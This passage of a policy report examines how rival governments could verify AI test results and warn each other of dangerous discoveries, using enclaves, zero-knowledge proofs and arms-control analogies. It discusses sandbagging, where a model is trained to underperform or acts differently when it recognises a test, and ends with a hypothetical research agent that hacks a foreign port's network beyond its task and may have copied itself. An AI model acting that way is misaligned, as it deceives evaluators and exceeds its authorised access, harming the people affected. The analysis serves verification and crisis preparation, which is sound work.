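Even an honest test with good elicitation gives only an estimate, because a different set of questions would have produced a slightly different score. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 62 correct answers out of 100, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 0.095. The model's true success rate on similar questions is probably between about 52% and 72%. If another model scores 70 on the same number of questions, the receiver can't be confident that the second model is better.

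With 1,000 questions, the range would narrow to 59–65%, which is still too wide if the two governments have agreed that 60% is the danger threshold. They would need about 2,300 questions to show that a model scoring 62% is really above 60%. It would be easier to agree beforehand that a score within ten points of the threshold counts as undecided.

Small tests are especially misleading when the model fails every time. If it fails all ten attempts at a break-in, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker could exploit that success rate by running a hundred copies, since only one has to succeed.

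### Secret questions for a secret model

The state sharing test results will not hand over an unreleased model, and the state receiving them will not want to reveal its test questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer that sees the questions can train the model to fail only those tasks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs secrecy on both sides, and that existing arrangements protect the tester especially poorly.

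The most developed answer is an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that not even the machine's owner can read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a procedure that two rivals could adapt:

1. Both sides read the program that will run the test and compute its hash.
2. The enclave loads the program and creates a new pair of keys. The chip signs a statement that contains the hash of the program and the public key.
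3. Each side checks the statement. The sender then encrypts its model with the enclave's key, and the receiver does the same with its questions and marking instructions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
5. It releases the total score and a second signed statement, which ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking instructions.

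The hashes let the receiver check later that the company registered the same model it tested. The short result also limits how much rigged marking instructions could leak about the weights. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it can reveal less than seven bits of information, and a pass or fail can reveal at most one.

Schnabl and colleagues built the system on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The model generated 1.84 tokens a second on ordinary processors, about a hundredth as fast as on a graphics chip outside an enclave. It scored 51% on a general-knowledge test, against 59% for the uncompressed model, so a receiver would also have to ask whether compression had weakened the model.

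Later tests used AI chips with built-in enclaves. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic on a trial that put biology questions to an open model on an Nvidia H100. The open model stood in for Anthropic's own, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with a proprietary model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how the team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on part of a private question set called AILuminate, without revealing the weights to the evaluators or the questions to Google.

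The pilot shows that the method works for a commercial model, but it falls short of what rivals would need. Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and AILuminate mainly tests whether a model gives harmful answers to users, not whether it can break into a network. Google also owned both the model and the cloud that ran the test. The enclave is meant to make that ownership harmless, but a rival would want the test run on a machine in a building that Google did not control.

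Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after some tuning, a newer generation of chips ran almost as fast with the protection on as without it. Security is the harder problem. Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks on enclaves, including some that infer secrets from side effects such as timing and some that give a processor false information about where its data is. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory using equipment that costs under $1,000. They extracted Intel and AMD processors' signing keys, which a government could use to sign a false score.

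The TEE.fail attack requires someone to open the machine, so guards from both sides would help more than a better encryption scheme. Guards would not help if the chip's maker had kept a copy of the key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can believe the result from the maker it trusts. The United States and China could use one American chip and one Chinese chip, but a flaw in either could then expose the model's weights and the test questions. If each chip has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw, using both raises the chance of at least one such flaw from 10% to 19%.

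### Proving a model's answers by mathematics

With a zero-knowledge proof, the receiver does not have to trust a chip. The sender commits to the model's weights, runs a question through the model, and produces a proof that those weights gave that answer. The receiver checks the proof without seeing the weights. The system that Karvonen and colleagues cited took 18 days to prove one long answer, which is far too slow for a crisis, but proving has since become much faster.

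In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests, one H100 proved about 110 tokens a second from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) says a previous system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick.

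| System | Model | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds, checking samples of the work | That is the aim, but part of the argument is unfinished |

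The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster method based on spot checks. That method reveals some of the weights with every proof, so it is poorly suited to rivals. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) estimates that a system like Sable would reveal a secret model after about 20,000 proofs.

Suppose the receiver sends 100 multiple-choice questions, each up to 1,024 tokens long. The company first commits to the model, which takes FlashProve about 39 minutes. One H100 could then prove all the answers in about 15 minutes. The proofs would total 1.9 gigabytes, and an ordinary server could check them in under half an hour. By default FlashProve proves only the one token that the model rates most likely to come next, which is enough here because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter.

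At 110 tokens a second, proving a single 50-million-token attempt at an agent test would take more than five days, and FlashProve's published tests cover at most 1,024 tokens at a time. It is therefore not yet practical to prove results from the tests that best measure the danger to a power grid, though using many chips together could shorten the wait.

The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one the company runs, an objection Song (2026) raises in *FlashProve-Next*. Chips normally round their results in ways that are hard to prove, so these systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg notes that FlashProve's converted model picked a different next token from the original at 7% to 9% of positions. But the effect on test scores may be small. Sable's conversion of two Qwen3 models changed their results on two standard tests by less than two points, far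 less than the margin of error on 100 questions.

A more serious drawback is that the sender has to see the questions to run them, so the receiver can't use them again. The proof also establishes only what the committed model answered, so a developer could train a model to fail and still produce a valid proof of its bad answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, and they seem better suited to confirming which model a company is running than to measuring what that model could do. To prove that its model has found one particular thing, such as a software flaw, a sender can use the methods in "Warning of a dangerous discovery without revealing the method".

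### What missile tests revealed

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to judge each other's weapons by their tests. A missile in a test flight radios its acceleration, fuel use and other measurements to engineers on the ground. During the Cold War each side listened to the other's signals, until the Soviet Union began to encrypt more of them. The START treaty of 1991 limited the total weight that each side's missiles could carry, so the negotiators needed those measurements. With a few exceptions, the treaty banned encrypting test signals, and it required the tester to hand over recordings after each flight, along with the information needed to interpret them.

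New START, its successor, had no limit on missile payload and required less disclosure. The two sides exchanged recordings of an equal number of launches, at most five a year, and each side chose which of its own launches to share. Russia had been reluctant to agree to more because it was developing new missiles and the United States was not, so full disclosure would have revealed more about Russia's program. In an AI exchange, whichever side was testing more new models would raise the same objection, and sharing results from an equal number of tests would be a sensible compromise.

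Missile tests, like AI tests, can understate capability, since a missile that carried three tonnes might have been able to carry four. This weakness mattered less for missiles because generals are unlikely to rely on a load they have never flown, and the other side's radar can detect a long-range flight. But a company can test an AI model a thousand times where rivals can't observe it, then submit only the worst result.

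A yearly exchange of test results would still help in a crisis. If each government knew how five of the other's models had scored on the same test before the crisis, it could judge whether a score of 62 was ordinary or alarming. The models would probably be old, but the exchange would also show how each side ran its tests, including any suspiciously low token limit.

### Devices that answer only yes or no

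Warhead inspections posed a problem more like that of the secret model. To verify that a state is dismantling real warheads, inspectors have to measure them, but radiation measurements can reveal the design. Engineers therefore developed the *information barrier*, a sealed device that takes a detailed measurement and displays only whether the object meets an agreed standard. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to Russian specialists at Los Alamos. The device measured a classified plutonium part and showed a pass or fail light for each of six properties, including whether the mass of plutonium was above a threshold.

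The host feared that the box would leak the design, and the inspector feared that the host had wired the light to stay green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without ever recording the secret measurement:

1. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with counts that form the reverse of a real warhead's image.
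2. The inspector decides at random which set to place behind a trusted warhead, such as one taken from a deployed missile, and which behind the object under test.
3. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds its own counts to those already loaded.
4. If the object is genuine, the two patterns cancel out and every detector shows about the same total, which reveals nothing about the design.

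If a host loaded one set to match a dummy, that set would have a 50% chance of being placed behind the real warhead, where the totals would not match.

No arms control treaty has yet used such a device to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but both designs carry over to an AI test fairly directly. The machine should report only a pass or a fail, and the receiver should choose both the machine and the object. For a model, the receiver would pick a server already in use and test whatever is on it, instead of accepting a file that the sender has prepared. The designers of the warhead devices never had to deal with sandbagging, because plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present. An AI developer, however, can train a model to do worse when it is under test.

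### Who gains from a misleading score

After an accident, the government of the country the agent came from has good reason to understate what the model can do. A weak model looks less like a weapon, and its escape looks less like negligence. A government trying to deter an attack may instead exaggerate the model's abilities, and so may a company trying to impress investors.

The receiver can expose an exaggeration by supplying a new problem of the kind the sender says its model can solve. A model without the ability will fail. If the sender says the model is too secret to demonstrate, the receiver should give the claim little weight. Understatement is harder to catch because a developer can always make its model fail on purpose. A receiver should therefore trust a demonstrated high score more than a low one, and plan its defences for a model somewhat better than its score.

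Sharing a truthful score can also put a country at a disadvantage. If a country is known to be strong in AI-assisted cyber defence, Guest and Williams note, a rival may put more money into sophisticated attacks or look for ways to compete that don't involve computers. The breakdown of a score can be more useful to a rival than the total. Suppose a model gets 90% on finding software flaws and 30% on avoiding detection. The rival would know to spend its money on monitoring its networks, and the model's developer would have lost an advantage without revealing anything about how the model works. A total score or a pass/fail result would not show the rival where the model is weak.

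It is less clear whether such disclosures speed up the race to build stronger AI. A government that overestimates its rival may race harder than one that knows the truth. But Guest and Williams cite two formal models with conflicting results. More disclosure makes the race more dangerous in the first model, but in the second it does so only where a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning.

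The case for keeping detailed test scores secret is weakest when thieves already have the model. They can run every test themselves, so secrecy mainly keeps the scores from the governments that have to defend against the model.

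## Warning of a dangerous discovery without revealing the method

A government may also need to warn a rival about a specific discovery by a model. Suppose the company whose agent attacked the grid operator learns that its newest model can forge the digital signatures on software updates for power-grid equipment. Grids in both countries accept updates signed this way, so a forger could install malicious software on thousands of machines. The company's government wants its rival to replace the signature scheme before someone else finds the weakness. Explaining the method would give the rival a weapon. But if the government sends only a warning, the rival may suspect a bluff, or a trick to move it to a scheme that the sender can already break.

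### A commitment to open after the repair

The sender can include a cryptographic commitment to a document describing the weakness and the method, then reveal the document once both countries have replaced the scheme. The receiver can then confirm that the sender had the finding by the date of the message, but before the reveal it has no new reason to believe the warning.

Once a government has opened three genuine commitments, others will more readily believe its fourth warning. But the sender also takes a risk, because if someone uses the weakness against the receiver before it is repaired, the opened commitment will show that the sender had the means to attack.

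The sender should say at the start when it will open the commitment. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), best practice for software is to wait 30 days between releasing a fix and publishing the technical details. Encryption takes much longer to replace. Britain's timetable allows until the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems, so a commitment made in December 2026 might stay closed for four years.

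### Problems that the receiver sets

A challenge can prove the ability at once:

1. The receiver creates a new pair of keys and sends the sender the public one.
2. It adds a sentence to sign, such as "Crisis channel test, 14 December, 09:00 UTC".
3. The sender returns a signature, and the receiver checks it with the public key in a fraction of a second.

The sender could produce a valid signature only by breaking the scheme or stealing the receiver's private key. The receiver can make theft very unlikely by creating the keys on a machine that has never been connected to a network. A valid signature then shows that the sender can forge signatures, but doesn't reveal the method.

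RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, allows a similar test. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a large number. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies 83 by 97 and sends 8,051. The factors take some searching to find but only one multiplication to check. Real RSA numbers usually have at least 617 digits.

The rival could submit a bank's real public key instead of a new one, and if the sender returned the factors, the rival could impersonate the bank. The sender can instead sign an agreed, harmless sentence, which proves the same ability without revealing the private key.

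Challenges work less well for a partial weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a standard cipher. The company could publish both because they affected no system in use. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers keys, but the AES attack is a subtler speed-up that is much harder to check.

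A receiver can sometimes test a speed-up on smaller keys. The best public attack on an elliptic-curve key, another common type, takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps for a key of *n* bits. Suppose a new attack takes 2^(0.4*n*). At the usual 256 bits, the work falls from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹⁰², which is still far out of reach, so the sender could not forge a real signature. At 140 bits, it falls from 2⁷⁰ to 2⁵⁶. At a trillion steps a second, the old attack would then take 37 years and the new one 20 hours.

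If the sender solves a 140-bit challenge overnight, it has either a better method or computers about 16,000 times faster than the receiver assumed. The result doesn't prove the method works as well at 256 bits. The time taken gives the receiver a rough idea of how strong the attack is.

### Proving a software flaw

A challenge would give away the method if the discovery were a flaw in software. The sender would have to break into a test machine, and the receiver could record the traffic and copy the attack. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The sender has a secret input that makes a program do something it never should, such as write outside its own memory. It runs the program on that input inside a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which simulates a computer and produces a proof that every step followed the rules. The receiver might then learn only this:

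"The sender knows an input that makes the program with this hash write outside its memory within 50 million steps."

Such a statement may prove less than it seems to, because many memory errors only crash a program. For stronger proof, the two sides could agree that it must demonstrate a more serious outcome, such as the program granting administrator access without a password.

Cheesecloth, a research system from 2023, produced proofs of this kind for older versions of two widely used programs. One of the flaws was Heartbleed, which let attackers read the memory of servers that used the OpenSSL encryption library. The sender has to prove every step, so longer runs take more work to prove. Cheesecloth reduced this work partly by revealing some information about which parts of the program ran, which could help a rival find the flaw. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic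 Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, note that earlier work seems to have used flaws that others had already reported. That earlier work therefore shows that the technique is feasible, but not how well it protects a flaw that nobody else knows.

### Google's secret attack

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, used a zero-knowledge proof to support their claim about an attack they had not published. The attack would break elliptic-curve cryptography, but it requires a larger quantum computer than anyone has built. The team estimated that the machine would need under half a million physical qubits, its basic units, which is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company consulted the US government and withheld the details to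 avoid helping attackers.

The proof concerned the most resource-intensive step of the attack. The team committed to its secret circuit, a list of elementary operations, by publishing a hash of it. A program then tested the circuit on 9,024 inputs and counted the resources the circuit used. It derived the inputs from the circuit, so the team could not simply choose easy ones.

A circuit that gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs would have a chance of 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10³⁹, of passing all 9,024 tests. With errors on only 0.1% of inputs, the chance would be about 1 in 8,300, and someone could cheat by trying thousands of slightly different circuits until one passed. Such a small error rate matters little because the attack only needs correct results on most inputs.

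About two weeks later, Trail of Bits exploited two bugs in the test program to produce a false proof that Google's original checking software accepted. If an operation had an invalid label, the program performed it but left it out of the count. The second bug let Trail of Bits use steps that no quantum computer could perform. Trail of Bits could find these bugs because Google had published its code. Google repaired the program, and the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. But a government that found a similar bug could "prove" a discovery it had never made, so rivals should let outsiders attack the test program before relying on it.

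The secret did not last long either. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that it lasted a few days, but the open reconstruction, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), dates from about two months after Google's announcement. By September, an open competition described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) had produced a better circuit than Google's. The figures below are for the step that Google tested, though the projects count resources slightly differently. Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

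| Circuit | Date in 2026 | Error-corrected qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | March | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Forgery by Trail of Bits | April | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million in fact |
| *ECDSA.Fail* | September | 1,162 | About 1.7 million |

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who worked on the Google paper, recalls meeting resistance when he wanted to publish the improvement. He thinks the secrecy partly backfired, because the announcement drew attention to the problem and revealed to other researchers that a solution existed.

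### What the proof and the repair give away

A proof has to specify its target, which narrows a rival's search. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their statement revealed two features of their design, though specialists would have guessed both. A proof about a flaw in a grid controller's software would reveal more. The rival could have its own models search that one program for a month, knowing that it contained a flaw.

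A software patch often reveals the flaw it fixes. Anyone with the old and new versions can compare them, see which lines have changed, and work out how to attack machines that still run the old one. The state sending the warning should therefore arrange for operators in both countries to receive the patch at the same time. If its own operators get the patch a week earlier, the rival's operators are exposed for that week, and the rival may think the delay was deliberate.

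### The encryption warning of December 2026

Two American AI companies recently faced this problem with a real discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers on 30 November. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for the move to those standards to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The disclosures concerned a separate discovery, but the NSA gave no details, so the public could not tell whether its warning was connected to Anthropic's announcement.

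Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the US government. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld the methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that neither the companies nor the government said whether the findings weaken the algorithms or break them completely.

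Even this short statement helps a rival's mathematicians. It rules out programming errors and the new standards, which the companies say rest on different mathematics. A specialist would look first at the older methods those standards are meant to replace, mainly RSA and elliptic curves.

The next day, Axios reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, the Trump administration had asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. This is consistent with there being no immediate threat, but a rival would still worry because the US government could decide to supply the computing power.

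Britain had confirmed the discovery before the companies spoke. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that it was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

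### What Beijing could check

The British confirmation is useful to a British bank, which has good reason to trust the centre. It would be less convincing to China. British and American intelligence agencies work closely together, and Britain's information came from the United States, so China could not treat the two countries' statements as independent evidence.

The companies promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Chinese engineers will be able to check whether many of the companies' public services have switched, because a computer that connects to a website can see which encryption methods the site supports. An early switch would be only weak evidence that the companies believe their own warning, since they had planned to switch anyway. If they abandoned one older method much sooner than the others,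 that might also reveal where the weakness lies.

A challenge through the incident channel would be far more convincing. If the companies can forge signatures, they could prove it with one forgery, and if they have only a speed-up, tests on small keys might show it. But China would learn from either result which cryptographic method is affected and roughly how badly, and the companies have withheld both.

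### Whether to warn a rival

The case for a warning is strongest when both countries depend on the same mathematics. China's signature standard, SM2, uses elliptic curves, so a general weakness in them could expose Chinese banks and power companies too. If criminals then used the weakness to shut down a Chinese power grid, Beijing, knowing the United States had found it first, might well blame the United States.

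Others may also soon make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes two research efforts that each solved the same problem using the same AI model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese models helped researchers find 63 weaknesses in proposed Chinese standards, 25 of them critical. But those proposals were experimental, and flaws are probably easier to find in new designs than in methods that experts have studied for decades.

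Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone else finds the weakness. The chance that it is still secret is 54% after one year and 29% after two. If the repair takes two years, someone else will probably find the weakness before it is fixed. A warning may lead to earlier discovery because people would know where to look. If it raised the monthly chance to 10%, the chance that the weakness stays secret for a year would fall to 28%.

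The main argument for silence is that a government might use the weakness to read its rival's military messages. In the grid case, those messages could help it learn whether the rival had ordered the attack. A warning would prompt the rival to change its encryption and might help the rival find the weakness while American systems were still exposed. Constantin reports that officials already fear China could steal the companies' work. Each extra detail in a warning would reduce China's need to do so.

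Silence can also be dangerous in a crisis, because a government that thinks its rival can read or forge its orders may act before it loses control of its forces. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, had already named two American models as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

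The balance between the benefit and risk of a warning depends largely on whether a repair exists. Without one, a warning gives the rival something to search for but little it can do to protect itself. Once a replacement is available, the sender can say which systems to change first and when to finish, without revealing the method. The public warning about the December findings has already drawn researchers' attention, so a private message of this kind would probably add little risk. It should go out when relations are calm, because "we can forge your signatures" would sound like a threat during a confrontation.

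If the rival does not trust the sender's choice of replacement, it can combine the old method with a new one that it chooses itself, so that an attacker has to break both. China is still selecting its own standards from 119 proposals, so it might prefer this to adopting American standards.

### Discoveries in biology and chemistry

These techniques cannot prove most dangerous findings in biology or chemistry. A computer can check a signature, but showing that an altered virus would spread more easily or that a new compound would be lethal takes laboratory work, and the experiment that would convince the receiver might also create the weapon. A zero-knowledge proof could show only that an agreed prediction program rates a secret design as dangerous, and the program may be wrong. A commitment would establish the date of the finding, but without a vaccine or treatment it might never be safe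 to reveal the contents.

A state could prove that safety software has a flaw without revealing the input that exposes it. For example, companies that make DNA to order use programs to screen out dangerous sequences. A state could prove that one of these programs approves a sequence it should reject under agreed rules, without revealing the sequence. This would show a gap in the screening, but not that the sequence would work.

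The receiver could also test the model's predictions against its own unpublished measurements of harmless compounds. Accurate predictions would make a warning more plausible, but they would not prove that the claimed discovery is real.

Within one country, scientists with security clearance can examine the finding. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that American developers report dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator, who would alert the agencies able to prepare defences before the information became public. One of its examples is an improved biological design tool that makes it easier to design pathogens. A rival state would have to take the scientists' conclusion on trust, so a warning to it should focus on precautions worth taking even if the warning is false, such as tighter screening of DNA orders.

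## Preparing the channel, and a worked exchange

Most evidence that could persuade a rival must be prepared before the incident. The seven steps below are in a workable order, and a government can start four of them without its rival's agreement.

| Step | Alone or together | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree a message format and vocabulary in both languages | Together | The receiver reads a promise into a loosely translated word |
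| 2. Exchange signing keys | Together | A third country impersonates one of the governments |
| 3. Deposit hashes of models and daily log commitments | Alone | A guilty government writes its cover story after the attack |
| 4. Agree test sets and challenges | Together | Each side picks the test that suits it |
| 5. Give companies legal permission to release records | Alone | Lawyers hold up the reply |
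| 6. Decide who may clear each disclosure | Alone | A duty officer spends the night looking for a minister |
| 7. Rehearse | Alone at first, then together | Officials discover the faults during a real attack |

### Words, keys and deposits

Washington and Beijing published different wordings of even the short AI agreement of September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". The difference hardly matters for a diplomatic meeting, but in a crisis notice, a message sent at 10:30 would be late under "by 10:00" and on time under "in the hour from 10:00".

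Other words are harder to translate. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese notice about a safety failure could reach an American general as a "security incident", which sounds like an attack. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, warns that the two governments may also use the same term for different aims, such as protecting users or the state's own technology. In 2015, China and the United States agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft intended to help their companies. Kimmel calls the promise unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent".

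The format should therefore describe things an engineer can observe. Negotiators could test it by having one team translate a sample notice into Chinese and another translate it back, then checking whether engineers would block the same machines after reading either version. They could start from existing work. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions three reports on AI terminology from an unofficial dialogue between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recommends China's official framework for grading AI risks as a reference for technical talks.

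Officials should hand over their public keys in person, because an impostor who controlled an email account could substitute a different key. Each side also needs a spare key and an agreed way to cancel a stolen one. Because AI models have found weaknesses in cryptography in use, each message should carry two signatures made with unrelated methods. A signed test message every week would show that the keys work and that someone is staffing the channel.

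A government can begin depositing hashes immediately. If eight companies each produce a root every hour, a hash tree can combine the day's 192 roots into a single hash. The government can post that hash on a public website, and the rival only has to save it. The companies must keep the underlying records, perhaps for a year, so that they can open them later.

The two sides need to agree on the tools, token limit and pass mark for tests of a model's abilities, while each keeps its own questions sealed. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test.

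### Permission and clearance

A company may withhold records because it fears breaking the law. Asia Society notes that the US Commerce Department has used export rules to bar "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so a lawyer might worry that the same rules cover a transcript sent to Beijing. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval, and a cautious lawyer might assume the ban also covers a foreign crisis desk. Each government could issue standing permission to share specified kinds of records, effective once its own crisis desk declares an incident. The permission should protect the company from penalties for sharing the records, but not from claims over harm its agent caused.

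Someone in government must also approve each disclosure, and at two in the morning engineers will want to send more than intelligence officers will. Settling the argument beforehand might produce rules like these:

| What the sender wants to release | Who can clear it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Times, addresses and the time of the next message | Duty officer | 15 minutes |
| Log records that the victim has asked for | Head of the technical desk, after the company removes other customers' data | 2 hours |
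| The agent's instructions, or a statement of what it can do | A minister, advised by the intelligence services | 6 hours |
| A visit, or a rerun of the model | The head of government or a named deputy | 12 hours |

If the first limit passes without an objection, the addresses should go out automatically. For the other items, the desk should tell the receiver that the sender is still deciding, so that nobody takes a slow approval as a sign of guilt. The official who keeps the record of past disclosures should see every item before it goes out, including those the duty officer clears.

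### Drills, dialogues and agencies so far

Several American groups have practised their own side of an AI crisis. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April with 14 cybersecurity executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It was the second of its kind and aimed to speed up the use of AI agents in defence. In July, members of two House committees played through a Taiwan crisis with simulated AI-backed attacks on American infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The scenario in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* is closer to the port case below. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory,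 followed by signs of foreign interference.

These exercises can teach officials whom to telephone, but not whether a rival would believe them. Participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue explored that question in a role-play involving two invented countries, DefenseScoop (2024) reports. A weapon from one country hit a plane and killed a pilot from the other, and the first country had to show that an algorithm was at fault. The participants soon recognised that nobody would believe this explanation if relations were tense. An official who described the exercise said that much work on safety standards and transparency would be needed beforehand.

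The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has held 14 rounds since October 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and adds that the dialogue can explore subjects before governments have settled their positions. That would make it a good place to test a message format. The two governments could then hold a joint rehearsal using an incident that is already public. This would fit Kyle Chan's proposal, reported by China Daily, to begin with "selective sharing" that includes discussion of public information. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be a suitable incident. One desk could play the victim's government and the other OpenAI's, and neither would have to disclose any new secrets.

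Official talks are less stable. The two governments held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it lapsed after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society blames the staffing, which relied on general diplomats and White House officials instead of institutions that could evaluate advanced models. It sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who understand the models are not the people who can make decisions.

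In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing advanced models, but its agreements with companies are voluntary and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence, but it is an intelligence service, which makes it an awkward partner for a rival. Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has access to the president but only a small staff for the subject.

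The Chinese foreign ministry can negotiate, but it lacks the rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. The Cyberspace Administration can reach the top leadership through few intermediaries. The China AI Safety and Development Association, sometimes treated as the counterpart to the American centre, is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

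These gaps should delay the fourth step more than the others, because it needs people who can both judge a model test and commit their government to the result. The computer emergency teams in both countries already know how to match network logs.

There is also a case for not waiting for the joint steps. Asia Society expects the wider dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce a lasting structure. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new models to fix open-source software. The sample is tiny and came mainly from Kimmel's own contacts, but these people have watched such talks fail.

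### An agent in a port

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have finished the preparations. On Sunday a laboratory in A asks a research agent to find out how long containers wait in the world's busiest ports. On Monday evening the agent cannot get figures from a port operator in B, so it breaks into the operator's network. One of its searches overloads the server that schedules the cranes. Loading stops, and eleven ships wait offshore. B's navy is on exercise that week, and its commanders suspect an attack.

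Hour 0 is 23:00 UTC on Monday, when the port's engineers find the intruder.

| Hour | From | Message in short form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | An intruder is inside a port operator's network, using these two addresses in your territory. Do you know the source? Save all logs. |
| 3 | A | A laboratory's research agent connected to your operator from 22:10 to 00:25 UTC through the nine addresses below. The laboratory has disconnected its servers. We do not know why it chose the port or whether it copied itself. Root of its log attached. Next message at hour 6. |
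| 6 | A | No copies found so far, and the search continues. Our president will make a public statement within the hour. Next message at hour 10. |
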